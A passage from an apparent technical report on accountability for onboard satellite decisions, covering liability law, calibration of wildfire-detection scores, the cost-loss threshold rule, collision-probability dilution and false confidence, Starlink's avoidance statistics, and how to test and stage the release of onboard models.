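In 2022 the European Commission tried to make fault easier to prove on Earth by proposing the AI Liability Directive, together with the revised Product Liability Directive. The AI Liability Directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved fault and met certain other conditions, the court could also have presumed that the fault had caused the system's output, or its failure to produce one.

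This would have suited claims over missed alerts, and companies could have claimed as well as individuals. A forestry company that proved the operator had knowingly used a failing sensor might not have had to prove that the sensor caused the missed alert. It would still have had to show that an alert would have saved its timber.

The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Even if adopted, the proposal would not have helped when nobody was at fault, and it did not cover claims between States.

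### What evidence could settle

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Nobody has published figures on how often a well-tested onboard model fails in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed, and no tribunal has ruled on a collision between two satellites that steer themselves. Accident reports would show whether blameless failures are common or whether investigators nearly always find that someone skipped a test. Premiums and policy exclusions will show whether insurers are withdrawing. The gap looks narrow on present evidence, and older obstacles, such as the missing standard of care and the sale of satellites in orbit, will probably defeat more claims than machine learning does.

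The dispute over who should bear a loss when no one is at fault is about fairness, so better data would not settle it. Chatzipanagiotis treats operators as equals who accept one another's risks when they go into space. The owner of a research satellite could answer that it accepted the risk of debris and human error, but not the risk from software that even the software's operator cannot fully predict.

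## When a risk score justifies action

Whoever is accountable for an onboard decision will at some point have to explain why a risk score was high enough to act on, or too low. A better explanation covers how often events with that score turn out to be real, and the consequences of acting on a false alarm or ignoring a real event. Saying only that the score passed the threshold explains little, because somebody chose the threshold.

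### What a calibrated score means

Suppose a wildfire model gives a score of 0.8 to 500 image tiles over a season. If about 400 of those tiles contain a fire, and the scores match the facts equally well at every other level, the model is calibrated. In symbols, for every score *s* that the model can give,

P(event | score = *s*) = *s*

The left side is the probability of an event among the cases that receive the score *s*.

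A model can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a calibrated model gives three groups of tiles fire-risk scores of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.25. Replacing each score with its square root gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The order is the same, so any test that depends only on the order gives the same result. But only 1% of the tiles that now score 0.1 contain a fire, so a recipient who believes the score overestimates their risk tenfold.

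If one tile in 10,000 contains a fire, a model that gives every tile a score of 0.0001 is perfectly calibrated but useless, because its scores don't distinguish tiles with fires from tiles without them.

An operator needs only a good ranking to choose the 50 most suspicious places to photograph on each orbit, but deciding whether one of them is worth a helicopter flight also requires a calibrated score.

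### The cost–loss rule

Let *C* be the cost of acting, which the recipient pays whether or not the fire is real. Let *L* be the loss that acting averts if it is real, and *p* the probability that it is. Doing nothing costs *p* × *L* on average, and acting costs *C*. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when *pL* > *C*, or

*p* > *C*/*L*

*L* includes only the damage that the action can prevent. If crews usually arrive when half the damage is done, *L* is half the value at risk. *C* includes easily overlooked costs, such as the risk that another fire starts while the only helicopter is away. The rule is based on averages, so an organisation that would not survive a single large loss may reasonably act at a lower probability.

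In a hypothetical example, a satellite scans 100,000 tiles, 10 of which contain a fire. Its model detects 80% of the fires and raises false alarms on 0.1% of the other tiles.

| | Fire | No fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 8 | about 100 | about 108 |
| No alert | 2 | about 99,890 | about 99,892 |

Only 8 of the 108 alerts, or 7.4%, are real. The model makes few mistakes per tile, but empty tiles outnumber fires by almost 10,000 to one.

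If sending a crew costs €5,000 and averts €200,000 of damage when there is a fire, the threshold is 2.5%, and the fire service should respond to these alerts. Its 108 trips cost €540,000 and avert €1.6 million of damage, even though crews find no fire on more than nine trips in ten. A high proportion of false alarms therefore does not prove that the threshold is badly set.

The conclusion depends on the 7.4% being accurate. Suppose the model's scores imply 7.4% but overstate the risk fourfold, as might happen if the operator starts selling the service in a wetter province. The true figure is then 1.85%, or two fires among 108 alerts. The trips still cost €540,000 but avert only €400,000 in losses, so the fire service would do better not to send crews. The alerts look the same in both provinces, so the fire service can discover the error only by counting how many alerts turn out to be fires.

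A cheap check can be worth more than a better threshold. If a phone call to a lookout costs €50 and the lookout is always right, checking all 108 alerts and sending crews only to the eight real fires costs €45,400 in total.

### Whose costs set the threshold

Other recipients of the same alerts have different costs. These figures are also invented:

| Recipient and action | Cost of acting | Loss averted | Threshold |
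|---|---|---|---|
| Landowner drives out to look | €50 | €100,000 | 0.05% |
| Fire service sends a crew | €5,000 | €200,000 | 2.5% |
| Power company shuts down a line | €60,000 | €300,000 | 20% |

No single onboard threshold suits all three. If the threshold is 20%, the satellite withholds many alerts the fire service would want. If it is 0.05%, the power company gets many messages it should ignore, and its staff may stop reading them.

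The costs and losses in the rule can also fall on different people, as when the fire service pays for the trip but the farmer owns the house. A service that counted only its own budget would set *L* close to zero and hardly ever send anyone. The threshold is therefore a policy choice, because somebody has to decide how much the farmer's loss counts.

Developers can make this choice without noticing if they pick the threshold that scores best on a standard measure of accuracy, as OroraTech's did for their evaluation. The usual measure, F1, is twice the number of correct alerts divided by the number of alerts plus the number of real fires. One more alert, with probability *p* of being correct, adds 2*p* on average to the top of the fraction and 1 to the bottom, so it raises F1 only if *p* is more than half of F1's current value. If the best F1 a model can reach is 0.6, this method puts the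 threshold at a probability of 30%. That would suit someone whose action costs 30% of the loss it averts, but it is 12 times too high for the fire service in the example.

It makes sense for the operator to be responsible for the threshold, because it decides what the onboard model may do. The maker can recommend a value, and recipients can supply their costs. But an operator that keeps the maker's default has still made a decision, and it should be able to name the person who approved the value and the losses that person considered.

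### Sending the score or only a yes or no

An operator can send the score with each alert so that recipients can decide for themselves what level of risk justifies action. Suppose an operator sends 108 fire alerts. Twelve have a calibrated score of 50%, and six of those are real fires. The other 96 have a score of about 2%, and two of those are real. A recipient who gets the alerts without scores may know that 7.4% of them are real, but can't tell whether a particular alert has a 50% or a 2% chance of being a fire.

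Without the scores, the power company should ignore every alert, because the 7.4% chance that an alert is a real fire is below its 20% threshold. It therefore gains nothing from the service. If it can see the scores, it can shut the line down for only the 12 strong alerts. This costs €720,000 and prevents €1.8 million of damage, assuming each fire would otherwise have cost the company €300,000. The fire service gains less from the scores. Skipping the 96 weak alerts raises its net benefit from €1.06 million to €1.14 million, but it also leaves two real fires burning until someone else reports them, and some fire chiefs would not want to defend that decision for a saving of €80,000.

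A risk score adds only a byte or so to a message, so bandwidth is no reason to leave it out. A better reason is that a volunteer brigade may have nobody who can work out the score at which to act. An operator that sends scores without advice is passing a difficult decision to people less able to make it, but it could send a recommended action along with the score.

An uncalibrated score can do more harm than no score, because a duty officer will read 0.8 as an 80% chance of fire. Until an operator has checked its scores against real fires, it is more honest to send a plain alert and state how many earlier alerts proved real.

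A satellite that sends scores still needs an onboard threshold below which it sends nothing. That threshold matters most to the recipient who would act on the lowest scores. If the satellite itself acts on the score, by deleting an image or firing a thruster, no recipient can choose a threshold, so the onboard one determines whether it acts.

### How operators calculate a collision probability

The best-studied risk score in orbit is calculated with a formula, not by a trained model. When two objects are due to pass each other, tracking data give an estimated miss distance *d*, with a typical error (standard deviation) of σ in each direction perpendicular to their relative path. The objects collide if the true distance is less than *R*, the sum of their radii.

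If the errors follow a bell curve that is equally wide in both directions, the probability density at the point where a collision would happen is exp(−*d*²/2σ²)/2πσ². The collision region is a disc of area π*R*². When *R* is much smaller than σ, the density hardly changes across the disc, so multiplying the two gives a good approximation:

*P* ≈ (*R*²/2σ²) · exp(−*d*²/2σ²)

Real errors are often far larger in one direction than the other, and operators use more exact methods, but the simple formula behaves in the same way. With a combined radius of 10 metres and an estimated miss of 200 metres, it gives:

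| Tracking error σ | Collision probability | Against a threshold of 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | Below |
| 141 m | 9 × 10⁻⁴ | Above |
| 1,000 m | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Below |

When σ is 50 metres, the tracking is good enough to show that the objects will almost certainly miss. When σ is 1,000 metres, the other object could be almost anywhere within a kilometre or two, so the small disc where a collision would happen contains only a tiny share of the probability. A satellite that acts only when the collision probability exceeds 10⁻⁴ would not act in either case, even though its data are good in the first and very poor in the second. The probability peaks when σ is *d*/√2, which is 141 metres here. Beyond that point, poorer tracking lowers the probability, an effect engineers call probability dilution.

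Dilution also explains why the estimated risk sometimes rises as the data improve. The calculated probability of a collision starts low, rises as new observations reduce the error and usually then falls. Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, give the asteroid 2024 YR4 as a recent example. They also describe a close approach between NASA's TIMED satellite, which cannot manoeuvre, and the defunct Cosmos 2221. The probability kept rising until the two passed each other without colliding.

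### False confidence

*Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017; published in a Royal Society journal in 2019) argues that dilution is a symptom of a deeper fault. If a tumbling satellite on a collision course fires a thruster in a random direction, a larger random push makes a collision less likely, because the satellite's path really varies. Worse radar data change only the estimate of the path, so they cannot make a collision less likely, yet the formula treats both kinds of uncertainty alike.

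The practical result is that real collisions can get low scores. Suppose two objects are heading for a direct hit. The estimated miss distance will vary with the tracking errors, and under the simple formula the share of such collisions that score below a threshold *T* is

missed share = *T* × 2σ²/*R*²

up to a maximum of 100%. The formula reproduces the results that Balch and colleagues obtained for 4.4 × 10⁻⁴, the level above which a NASA team treated an encounter as high risk. When the tracking error is 10 times the combined radius, the threshold catches 91.2% of direct hits. At 20 times it catches 64.8%, and beyond 33.74 times it catches none, because no possible observation could then produce a score that high. For objects with a combined radius of 5 metres, that point comes at an error of about 170 metres, and errors of hundreds of metres are usual.

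| σ/*R* | Missed at 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | Missed at 10⁻⁴ | Missed at 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8% | 2% | 0.006% |
| 20 | 35% | 8% | 0.02% |
| 50 | 100% | 50% | 0.15% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 0.6% |

Carpenter and colleagues confirmed one of these values by simulating 10,000 predictions for a direct hit, with a tracking error of 100 metres and a combined radius of 10 metres. Of these predictions, 2% had a risk score below 10⁻⁴. Someone who took that threshold to mean one chance in 10,000 of wrongly dismissing a collision would underestimate the chance by a factor of 200.

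The theorem in the title generalises the problem. For any level of belief short of certainty, and any frequency short of always, there is a false statement to which the method gives at least that much belief at least that often. The proof uses a region around the true value so small that it receives almost no probability. Since probabilities add up to one, the false statement that the true value lies outside the region receives a probability close to one. For two satellites on course to collide, the small region is their combined size, and the false statement is that they will miss.

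### What a low probability can and cannot justify

The theorem is consistent with collision probabilities being calibrated in the sense defined above. Calibration concerns how many encounters with a given score end in a collision, whereas false confidence concerns how many collisions had a low score beforehand. Suppose 20,000 encounters each have a calibrated collision probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵. On average, one of them will end in a collision, but an operator using a threshold of 10⁻⁴ would not act on any of them.

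Under the cost–loss rule, the operator should move a satellite only when the expected loss avoided exceeds the cost of the manoeuvre. If each manoeuvre costs €1,000 and a collision €10 million, moving in all 20,000 cases would cost €20 million to save €10 million. But if the operator told its insurer that these encounters were safe, it claimed more than the scores could support.

A defender of the usual calculation still has to show that the scores are calibrated. Carpenter and colleagues explain that the formula gives a true probability of collision if, before any tracking, the other object was equally likely to be anywhere. They find that restricting this assumption to the region operators screen usually makes little difference. *Space Oddity?* (2021), however, concludes that the calculated probability tends to be too low, because tracking errors make the estimated distance larger on average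 than the true one. Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues give this bias as one reason to replace the probability with a different test in *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability* (2025). They call the probability uncalibrated, meaning that a threshold on it does not control the rate of missed collisions. This is a different property from whether the probability matches the observed frequency of collisions.

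### Alternatives to the probability, and their cost

Balch and colleagues propose drawing an ellipsoid around each satellite's estimated position, large enough to contain the true position 99.9% of the time, and moving a satellite whenever the two ellipsoids overlap or come within the satellites' combined radius of each other. At most 0.227% of real collisions would then go undetected, however poor the tracking, provided the stated errors are correct. Poor tracking makes the ellipsoids larger, so it produces more warnings instead of fewer.

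Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, accept the criticism but propose a different remedy. They calculate how confident one can be that the miss distance lies below any given value, using a method designed to be right at the stated rate over repeated observations. In one example, the two objects have a combined radius of 2 units and a true miss distance of 1.99, so they collide. The observed distance is 5 and the error 2.5. Their method gives 22% confidence in a collision. The usual calculation gives about 5%, and its 90% interval for the distance, from 2.01 to 9.57, just excludes the true value. They add that experienced analysts already know about dilution and use a high probability to identify dangerous encounters, without treating a low one as a guarantee of safety. This is a fair defence of analysts who also look at the tracking error, but it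 does not apply to a satellite whose software only compares one number with a threshold.

The test that Elkantassi and colleagues studied reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the objects will collide. The operator dismisses the encounter only if the data contradict this strongly enough. The researchers compared the test with the usual rule on 76,225 encounters from NASA records, using the data available about 12 hours before each closest approach. The collision probability used in the usual rule reached 10⁻⁴ in 315 encounters. With the same number as its cut-off, the test flagged 11,576. A cut-off of 10%, which makes encounters much easier to dismiss, still flagged 5,246 but missed 79 of the 315.

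None of the recorded encounters ended in a collision, so the comparison shows how many more manoeuvres the test would require but not how many satellites it would save. To estimate its benefit, Carpenter and colleagues altered the records of 19,317 encounters to create artificial hits and misses, and found that the test distinguished hits from misses better than the collision probability did. However, half of their cases were hits, whereas real collisions are so rare that the team counts only one missed detection in operations, the Iridium collision of 2009. Operators would have to decide whether reducing the already small chance of a missed detection is worth many more manoeuvres, and the cost–loss rule applies to that decision too.

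Obtaining more tracking data is often better than either moving the satellite or keeping it on course. Analysts on the ground can request more data several days ahead, but a satellite that is out of contact with the ground cannot. Its operator should therefore at least give it the tracking error along with the collision probability, and decide beforehand what it should do when the error is too large for the probability to mean much. Mediasat's *Starlink satellites dodged collisions over 207,000 times in six months* (2026) summarises a similar proposal from an article in The Space Review, that every alert should state the age of the observations, the model behind the calculation and the uncertainty in position and velocity.

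Few operators seem to have chosen their thresholds by weighing errors in this way. According to Carpenter and colleagues, the usual values developed over decades, largely without regard to error rates. An operator that defends 10⁻⁴ as common practice may therefore be relying on a number that nobody has justified.

### Starlink's automated avoidance

SpaceX, the largest user of automated avoidance, states that its Starlink satellites manoeuvre when the probability of collision exceeds 3 × 10⁻⁷, or 3 in 10 million, in a report to the US communications regulator covering December 2025 to May 2026 (SpaceX, 2026). It gives the industry standard as 10⁻⁴, which is more than 300 times higher and was also the common threshold at the time of the near miss with ESA's Aeolus in 2019. SpaceX also applies criteria based on miss distance.

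According to Mediasat, a probability above 1 in 10,000 typically prompts several teams at ESA to start working on a plan, and the satellite moves only if people decide that it should. On a Starlink satellite, passing the threshold starts the manoeuvre. The Space Review article objects that the same probability can call for different decisions, depending on how old the data are, how much propellant is left, and whether the other object can move or carries a crew. In the cost–loss rule, these facts change *C*, *L* or how far *p* can be trusted, and a fixed threshold does not account for them.

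A very low threshold can still make sense. If a small automated manoeuvre costs €10 in propellant and lost service, a threshold of 3 × 10⁻⁷ implies that a collision would cost about €33 million. That is plausible if the figure includes the other satellite and the danger from debris to others in nearby orbits. The low threshold also largely solves the dilution problem. When the tracking error is 100 times the combined radius, a threshold of 10⁻⁴ flags no direct hits, while SpaceX's threshold flags all but 0.6% of them.

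Acting at a low risk threshold leads to a very large number of manoeuvres. SpaceX counted 207,152 in the six months, 65,137 by its first-generation satellites and 142,015 by its second generation. A second-generation satellite manoeuvres about 46 times a year. Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) gives 50,666 manoeuvres for the six months to November 2024 and 144,404 for the next six. SpaceX also lowered its threshold during that second period, as de Selding's *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* points out, so the increase does not show that orbits became three times as dangerous. De Selding's later article, *SpaceX: 148,696 Starlink collision maneuvers in 6 months ending Nov 30*, gives 148,696 for the following half-year. The fleet has also grown, from about 6,000 satellites in 2024 to more than 10,000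 in June 2026, according to Space.com's *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*.

SpaceX's choice also affects other operators. Outside special agreements, other satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times in the latest six months, so an operator with a threshold of 10⁻⁴ can usually leave the manoeuvring to SpaceX. But it has to track thousands of satellites that often change course. An article in The Space Review warns that one satellite's manoeuvre can alter the predictions for others and cause further close approaches.

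SpaceX also lists 22 events in which a satellite did not reduce the risk as intended. In three of them, an outage at Space-Track.org, the website that distributes US tracking data, delayed the warning. The other 19 came from late or poor predictions of where the other object would be, and five of those involved one old spacecraft with long booms that radar tracks badly. These are the company's own figures, and few other operators have to publish anything comparable.

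Most of the recorded failures began with the score's input data. SpaceX complains that some operators understate the errors in the predicted paths they publish, and that others publish no paths. According to WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026), in half a year SpaceX counted some 164,000 close approaches within four hours of a manoeuvre that another operator had not announced. Only about half of the operators whose manoeuvring satellites Starlink encountered in 2026 shared their flight paths.

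Even a very cautious threshold can miss many collisions if the tracking error is understated. Suppose two objects with a combined radius of 10 metres are heading for a direct hit, and the true tracking error is 150 metres. If the software receives the correct error, SpaceX's threshold of 3 × 10⁻⁷ misses about one such collision in 7,400. If the other operator's published data imply an error of only 50 metres, the same threshold misses 29% of them, unless a separate distance rule catches some. A tribunal investigating such a collision would find that SpaceX had chosen a far stricter threshold than its peers, and that the more serious mistake was in the other operator's data.

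## How to test a risk score before relying on it

An engineer can check a collision probability against its formula and the tracking data. A trained wildfire model has no such formula, so an operator can find out what a score of 0.8 means only by comparing many scores with what was really on the ground. This takes five steps:

1. Test the model on held-out data, meaning images that its developers did not use to build it.
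2. Run it in orbit without authority to act, so that it scores images but sends no alerts.
3. Compare its detections with those of independent sensors and with reports from the ground.
4. Release it in stages, starting where a mistake costs least.
5. Test it again after every change to the model, the satellite or the area it watches.

Mistakes are easiest to correct in the first step, but that step uses stored images. The later steps test the model on board its satellite, over the places it will monitor.

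### Testing on held-out data

Developers normally divide their images into three sets. They fit the model to the training set, use the validation set to compare versions and choose a threshold, and keep the test set for a final measurement. The European Space Agency, national agencies and industry agree on common space standards through ECSS, whose *Machine learning handbook* (2024) advises using the test set only once. A developer who tries 20 versions on the test set and keeps the best has chosen partly by luck, so the result will probably overstate how well that version works.

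Information can also leak from the test set into training. According to ECSS, a common symptom is suspiciously good results in testing and poor ones in service. Large fires make leakage easy because they burn for days. If Monday's image is in the training set and Tuesday's is in the test set, the model is partly tested on a fire it was trained on. Splitting the images by place reduces this risk. Traba, Rijlaarsdam and colleagues (2026) used such a split for a model that detects wildfires and volcanic eruptions, described in *Towards onboard thermal hotspots segmentation with raw multispectral satellite imagery*.

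A test result also depends on how the fire pixels were labelled. Traba and colleagues labelled a pixel as fire when at least four of five detection algorithms agreed. Their model's F1 of 0.986 therefore measures agreement with those algorithms. If most of them missed a fire, the labels omit it, and missing it does not lower the model's score.

Small test sets are another weakness. Heydrich and colleagues labelled 136 images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 and 33 from AVIRIS, a NASA airborne sensor, and kept a tenth of each for testing, or about 14 Sentinel-2 images and three from AVIRIS. On the AVIRIS images, the overlap between predicted and labelled fire ranged from 55% to 75%, depending on which three infrared bands the model used. The team attributes the differences to the bands, but with so few test images they could easily be due to chance.

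A model can do well on a large test overall and still do badly on some kinds of case, so the ECSS handbook recommends "slicing", which means testing important groups of cases separately. Fires on peatland would be one such group. *PyroFocus*, by Moussa, Williams and colleagues, gives an example from NASA's airborne fire data. The simplest network in the paper classified 20% of smouldering image patches as having no fire, but almost none of the flaming ones. A fire service that wants to catch fires early needs the figure for smouldering patches more than the average across all patches.

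### What the OroraTech study measured

The OroraTech study, published in May 2026, shows the value and limits of a careful held-out test. Rötzer and colleagues collected 839 scenes from August 2023 to August 2025 and marked the fires by hand. They used 589 for training, 126 for validation and 124 for the final test.

The main measure was average precision, which is calculated by ranking all pixels by score and lowering the threshold for flagging them step by step. At each step, precision is the share of flagged pixels that are fire, and recall is the share of fire pixels that the model has flagged. Average precision is the mean precision over all levels of recall. The best model reached 0.699. A perfect model would reach 1, and one that scored pixels at random would get about 0.0001, the proportion of fire pixels in the test images.

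Large fires contain most of the fire pixels, so a model can do well on this measure and still miss small fires. The team therefore also scored detection by event, treating each connected patch of fire pixels as one fire and counting it as detected if the model flagged any part of it. The best model's event-level F1 was 0.744. The fastest version scored 0.69, with an average precision of 0.640.

| Version | Average precision | Event-level F1 | Time for eight tiles |
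|---|---|---|---|
| Best conventional model | 0.650 | 0.73 | 104 ms |
| Fastest pretrained model | 0.640 | 0.69 | 65 ms |
| Most accurate pretrained model | 0.699 | 0.744 | 141 ms |

The test scenes averaged about 77 tiles each, so the most accurate version would take less than a second longer per scene than the fastest. That delay is small compared with a ten-minute target for delivering an alert.

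The F1 figure combines missed fires and false alerts into one number. A model that detects 98% of fires, but for which 40% of alerts are false, has the same F1 (0.744) as a model that detects 60% of fires and for which 2% of alerts are false. A fire service would use these two models differently, so it needs the miss rate and the proportion of false alerts separately.

The team also compared the model's detections in one scene with VIIRS detections made within ten minutes of them. It drew an 800-metre buffer around every detection and merged overlapping buffers into clusters. Both systems found 103 clusters, VIIRS alone found 33, and the model alone found three. If VIIRS were always right, the model would have found 76% of the fires, and 97% of its detections would be real. But the two sensors differ in resolution and viewing angle, and the three clusters that only the model found coincide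 with clear signs of heat. Rötzer and colleagues treat the comparison as a check on whether the sensors agree, not a precise benchmark. One scene also cannot show how the model performs in other regions or seasons.

About 91% of the test tiles had no fire, so the model could have raised false alarms on them. But every scene contained a fire somewhere. A satellite in service also passes over cities, deserts and wet forests where nothing is burning, and the study gives no false alarm rate for such scenes.

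The study gives no calibration result either. The word "uncalibrated", which appears throughout, refers to the sensor's raw readings. Average precision does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. The raw scores may be too high. Because fires are rare, the developers gave the model extra fire tiles during training, and a model trained this way tends to overestimate the probability of fire.

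### Reliability diagrams and the Brier score

To test calibration, a developer groups cases by score and counts how many in each group were real. Suppose a wildfire model gives 1,000 tiles one of three scores:

| Score | Tiles | Real fires | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 700 | 35 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 100 | 65 | 65% |

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency against the score. The points for a calibrated model lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. Here all three points lie below it, so the model overstates the risk at every level. The diagram should also show the number of cases behind each point, because a point based on five tiles can fall far from the diagonal by chance.

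The Brier score sums up the errors in one number. If *s* is the score for a tile and *y* is 1 when the tile contains a fire and 0 when it does not, the Brier score is the average of (*s* − *y*)² over all tiles. Lower is better, and in this example it is 0.114. For cases grouped by score, it divides into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between the score and the observed frequency, which is 0.016 here. A perfectly calibrated model would have a reliability of zero. Resolution measures how far the observed frequencies in the groups differ from the overall frequency of 16%, and it is 0.0364. A higher resolution means the model separates dangerous tiles from safe ones better. Uncertainty is 0.16 × 0.84, or 0.1344, and depends only on how common fires are. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.016 − 0.0364 +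 0.1344 = 0.114.

Measuring reliability and resolution separately helps a developer decide what to repair. Poor reliability is often easy to correct if the developer has enough confirmed cases. Poor resolution means the model separates fires from other things poorly, and improving it may require better images or a better sensor.

When events are rare, the Brier score can mislead in the same way as simple accuracy. A model that gave every pixel in OroraTech's test images a score of zero would have a Brier score of about 0.0001. Developers should therefore compare a model's Brier score with that of a model that always predicts the average frequency. In the example with 1,000 tiles, the model's Brier score is 0.114, and always predicting the average frequency would give 0.1344.

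### Correcting the scores

Recalibration replaces each score with a better estimate of the probability. In the example, the developer could replace 0.1 with 0.05, 0.5 with 0.3 and 0.9 with 0.65. This would reduce the Brier score to 0.098, since the reliability part would fall to zero and the resolution would stay the same.

A real model gives thousands of different scores, so developers fit a curve to correct them. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of the odds by a single number. If that number is 2, a score of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1). But a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5, so temperature scaling could not correct the middle group in the example. Platt scaling can also move all the scores up or down. Isotonic regression fits any curve that never falls, but it needs more data and can fit chance patterns in a small sample.

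The developer needs one set of cases to fit the curve that converts raw scores into probabilities, and another to check it. The conversion takes very little computing, and the operator can do it on the ground if the satellite sends the raw score. The onboard threshold still uses raw scores, so the operator has to work out which raw score corresponds to the probability at which it wants an alert.

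### When events are rarer than in the test

Even a well-calibrated score can be badly wrong when events are less common in service than in the test. Suppose 10% of all tiles in the test contained a fire, as did 80% of the tiles that scored 0.8. The operator then uses the model in a region where only 0.1% of tiles contain a fire. If fires and everything else look the same as they did in the test, only about 3.5% of the tiles that score 0.8 in that region will contain a fire.

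The calculation is easiest in odds. Before anyone looks at an image from the test, the odds of a fire are 1 to 9. A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, so the evidence in the image multiplied the odds by 36. In the new region the starting odds are 1 to 999. The same evidence raises them to 36 to 999, which is a probability of about 3.5%. As a formula, with π for the share of real events in the test and π′ for the share in service,

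new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] ÷ [π/(1 − π)]

| Score, correct at 10% prevalence | Probability at 1% | Probability at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.8 | 26.7% | 3.5% |
| 0.95 | 63.3% | 14.6% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 47% |

Under the cost–loss rule, a 3.5% chance may still justify sending a crew. The original score would have to be about 0.998 for the true probability in the new region to be 80%.

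The share of real events can vary a lot within one project. In OroraTech's data, fire made up 0.018% of the valid pixels in the training images but only 0.006% in the validation images. An operator should estimate the share for its own region from fire records, probably separately for wet and dry months. The model's own alerts are unsuitable because they include false alarms and leave out missed fires.

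The correction fails if the new region also looks different. For example, if it has many greenhouses that reflect sunlight, high scores will include more false alarms than the formula predicts. The operator then needs new test images from that region.

### Testing the version that flies

The model on a satellite is seldom the one its developers trained. To save memory and time, they may store its internal numbers, called weights, with fewer digits or remove some of its connections. Rötzer and colleagues compared 16-bit and 32-bit versions of their model and found that average precision differed by about half a percentage point. Traba and colleagues found that their model performed better after conversion. They suggest that the lower numerical precision may have reduced overfitting, or that the conversion changed some of the network's layers. Another model might perform worse after conversion.

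The developer should run the original and compressed versions on the same images, compare their scores tile by tile and repeat the reliability diagram. If compression raised scores of 0.6 to 0.8 without changing the order of the tiles, average precision would stay the same, but more alerts would pass a threshold of 0.7. The developer should also run the test on the type of computer the satellite carries. Moussa and colleagues designed their system for use on board but measured its speed on a powerful data-centre processor, so it is unclear from those times whether it would keep up in orbit.

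Radiation can change the model after launch. A charged particle may flip a single bit in the computer's memory, and the effect depends on which bit. If a weight of 0.5 is stored in the usual 16-bit format, flipping its last bit changes it to about 0.5005, which hardly matters. Flipping the highest bit of its exponent changes it to 32,768. The damaged model may flag every tile or, worse, none.

Before launch, engineers can flip bits in a copy of the model and count how often a decision changes. In orbit, the software can compare a checksum of the stored weights with the correct value before each pass. It can also run the model on a few stored images with known scores, which may reveal faults in the processor as well as in the weights.

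### Running in orbit without authority

In a trial without authority, the onboard model scores real images, but nobody acts on the results. The satellite has to send down both the scores and the images so that people can compare them, which uses some of the bandwidth that onboard processing was supposed to save.

Heydrich and colleagues report that the Canadian satellite Persistence, launched in June 2025, normally sends down its unprocessed images along with its models' output. Their wildfire models were trained on infrared images, but the satellite carries an ordinary colour camera, which shows smoke better than flames. Images from orbit confirmed the team's expectation that the two kinds of data would differ too much, and the team can send retrained models to the satellite. The team checks smoke plumes against three public services that map fires, but it has only a limited number of confirmed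 cases so far. A fire service receiving alerts from the first models would have been relying on models trained for another kind of camera.

A trial like this should include ordinary days, because an operator that points the satellite only at known fires will learn little about false alarms elsewhere.

### Why checking the alerts cannot reveal misses

An operator that follows up every alert learns how many were false, but not how many fires the model missed. Suppose the model sends 100 alerts and 90 turn out to be real. The alert log would be the same whether the region had 95 fires, of which the model missed about 5%, or 900, of which it missed 90%.

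To find fires the model missed, the operator needs a list of fires compiled without the model, such as fire service records or detections from another satellite. If it has kept the images that produced no alert, it can also have people examine a random sample of them. Random samples work poorly for very rare events, though. If one image tile in 10,000 contains a fire, checking 10,000 tiles that produced no alert would find about one fire even if the model had missed every fire.

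Two sensors can still miss the same fire. In the scene that OroraTech compared with VIIRS, a standard estimate is that both systems missed about one fire (33 × 3 ÷ 103). This assumes that the two systems miss fires independently. That is doubtful because both sensors detect heat, so both would have trouble with thick cloud or a very small fire. Reports from people on the ground are valuable because people there miss fires for different reasons.

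### How many cases are enough

For a score that should be right in a proportion *p* of cases, the number of alerts needed to check it to within a margin *E*, at 95% confidence, is approximately

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*E*²

For a score of 0.9 and a margin of five percentage points, this gives 139 alerts. All 139 must have scores close to 0.9, so a full reliability diagram takes many more. Misses need a different calculation. If a model misses 1% of events, the chance that it detects *n* events in a row is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 299.

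| Claim to check at 95% confidence | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| A score of 0.9 is right to within 5 points | 139 alerts |
| A score of 0.5 is right to within 5 points | 385 alerts |
| A corrected score of 3.5% is right to within 1 point | 1,298 alerts |
| The miss rate is below 10% | 29 confirmed events without a miss |
| The miss rate is below 1% | 299 confirmed events without a miss |
| The miss rate is below 1%, after one miss | 473 confirmed events |

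These figures assume that the cases are independent. Fifty fires in one scene share the same weather, sensor and viewing angle, so they provide much less evidence than 50 fires on different days. The 136 clusters that VIIRS found in OroraTech's scene could not support a general claim about how often the model misses fires, even if the model had found every cluster.

Few makers of wildfire detectors could honestly claim that their product misses less than 1% of all fires, because some fires are too small to detect or burn under cloud. A maker can instead make a narrower claim, for instance about fires above a certain size in clear weather, and collect 299 such fires to test it.

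Operators can't test a collision risk score by counting collisions, because nobody will ever observe 299 of them under comparable conditions. They have to test the parts of the calculation instead, for example by checking whether objects are as close to their predicted positions as the stated tracking errors imply.

### Releasing the model in stages

The number of cases needed also determines how quickly an operator can release a model. If a region produces 12 alerts a week with scores near 0.9, checking that score to within five percentage points takes almost three months. In the meantime, the operator could send alerts only to its own analysts, and then to one fire service that still has its lookout towers, before sending them to services that depend on the satellite.

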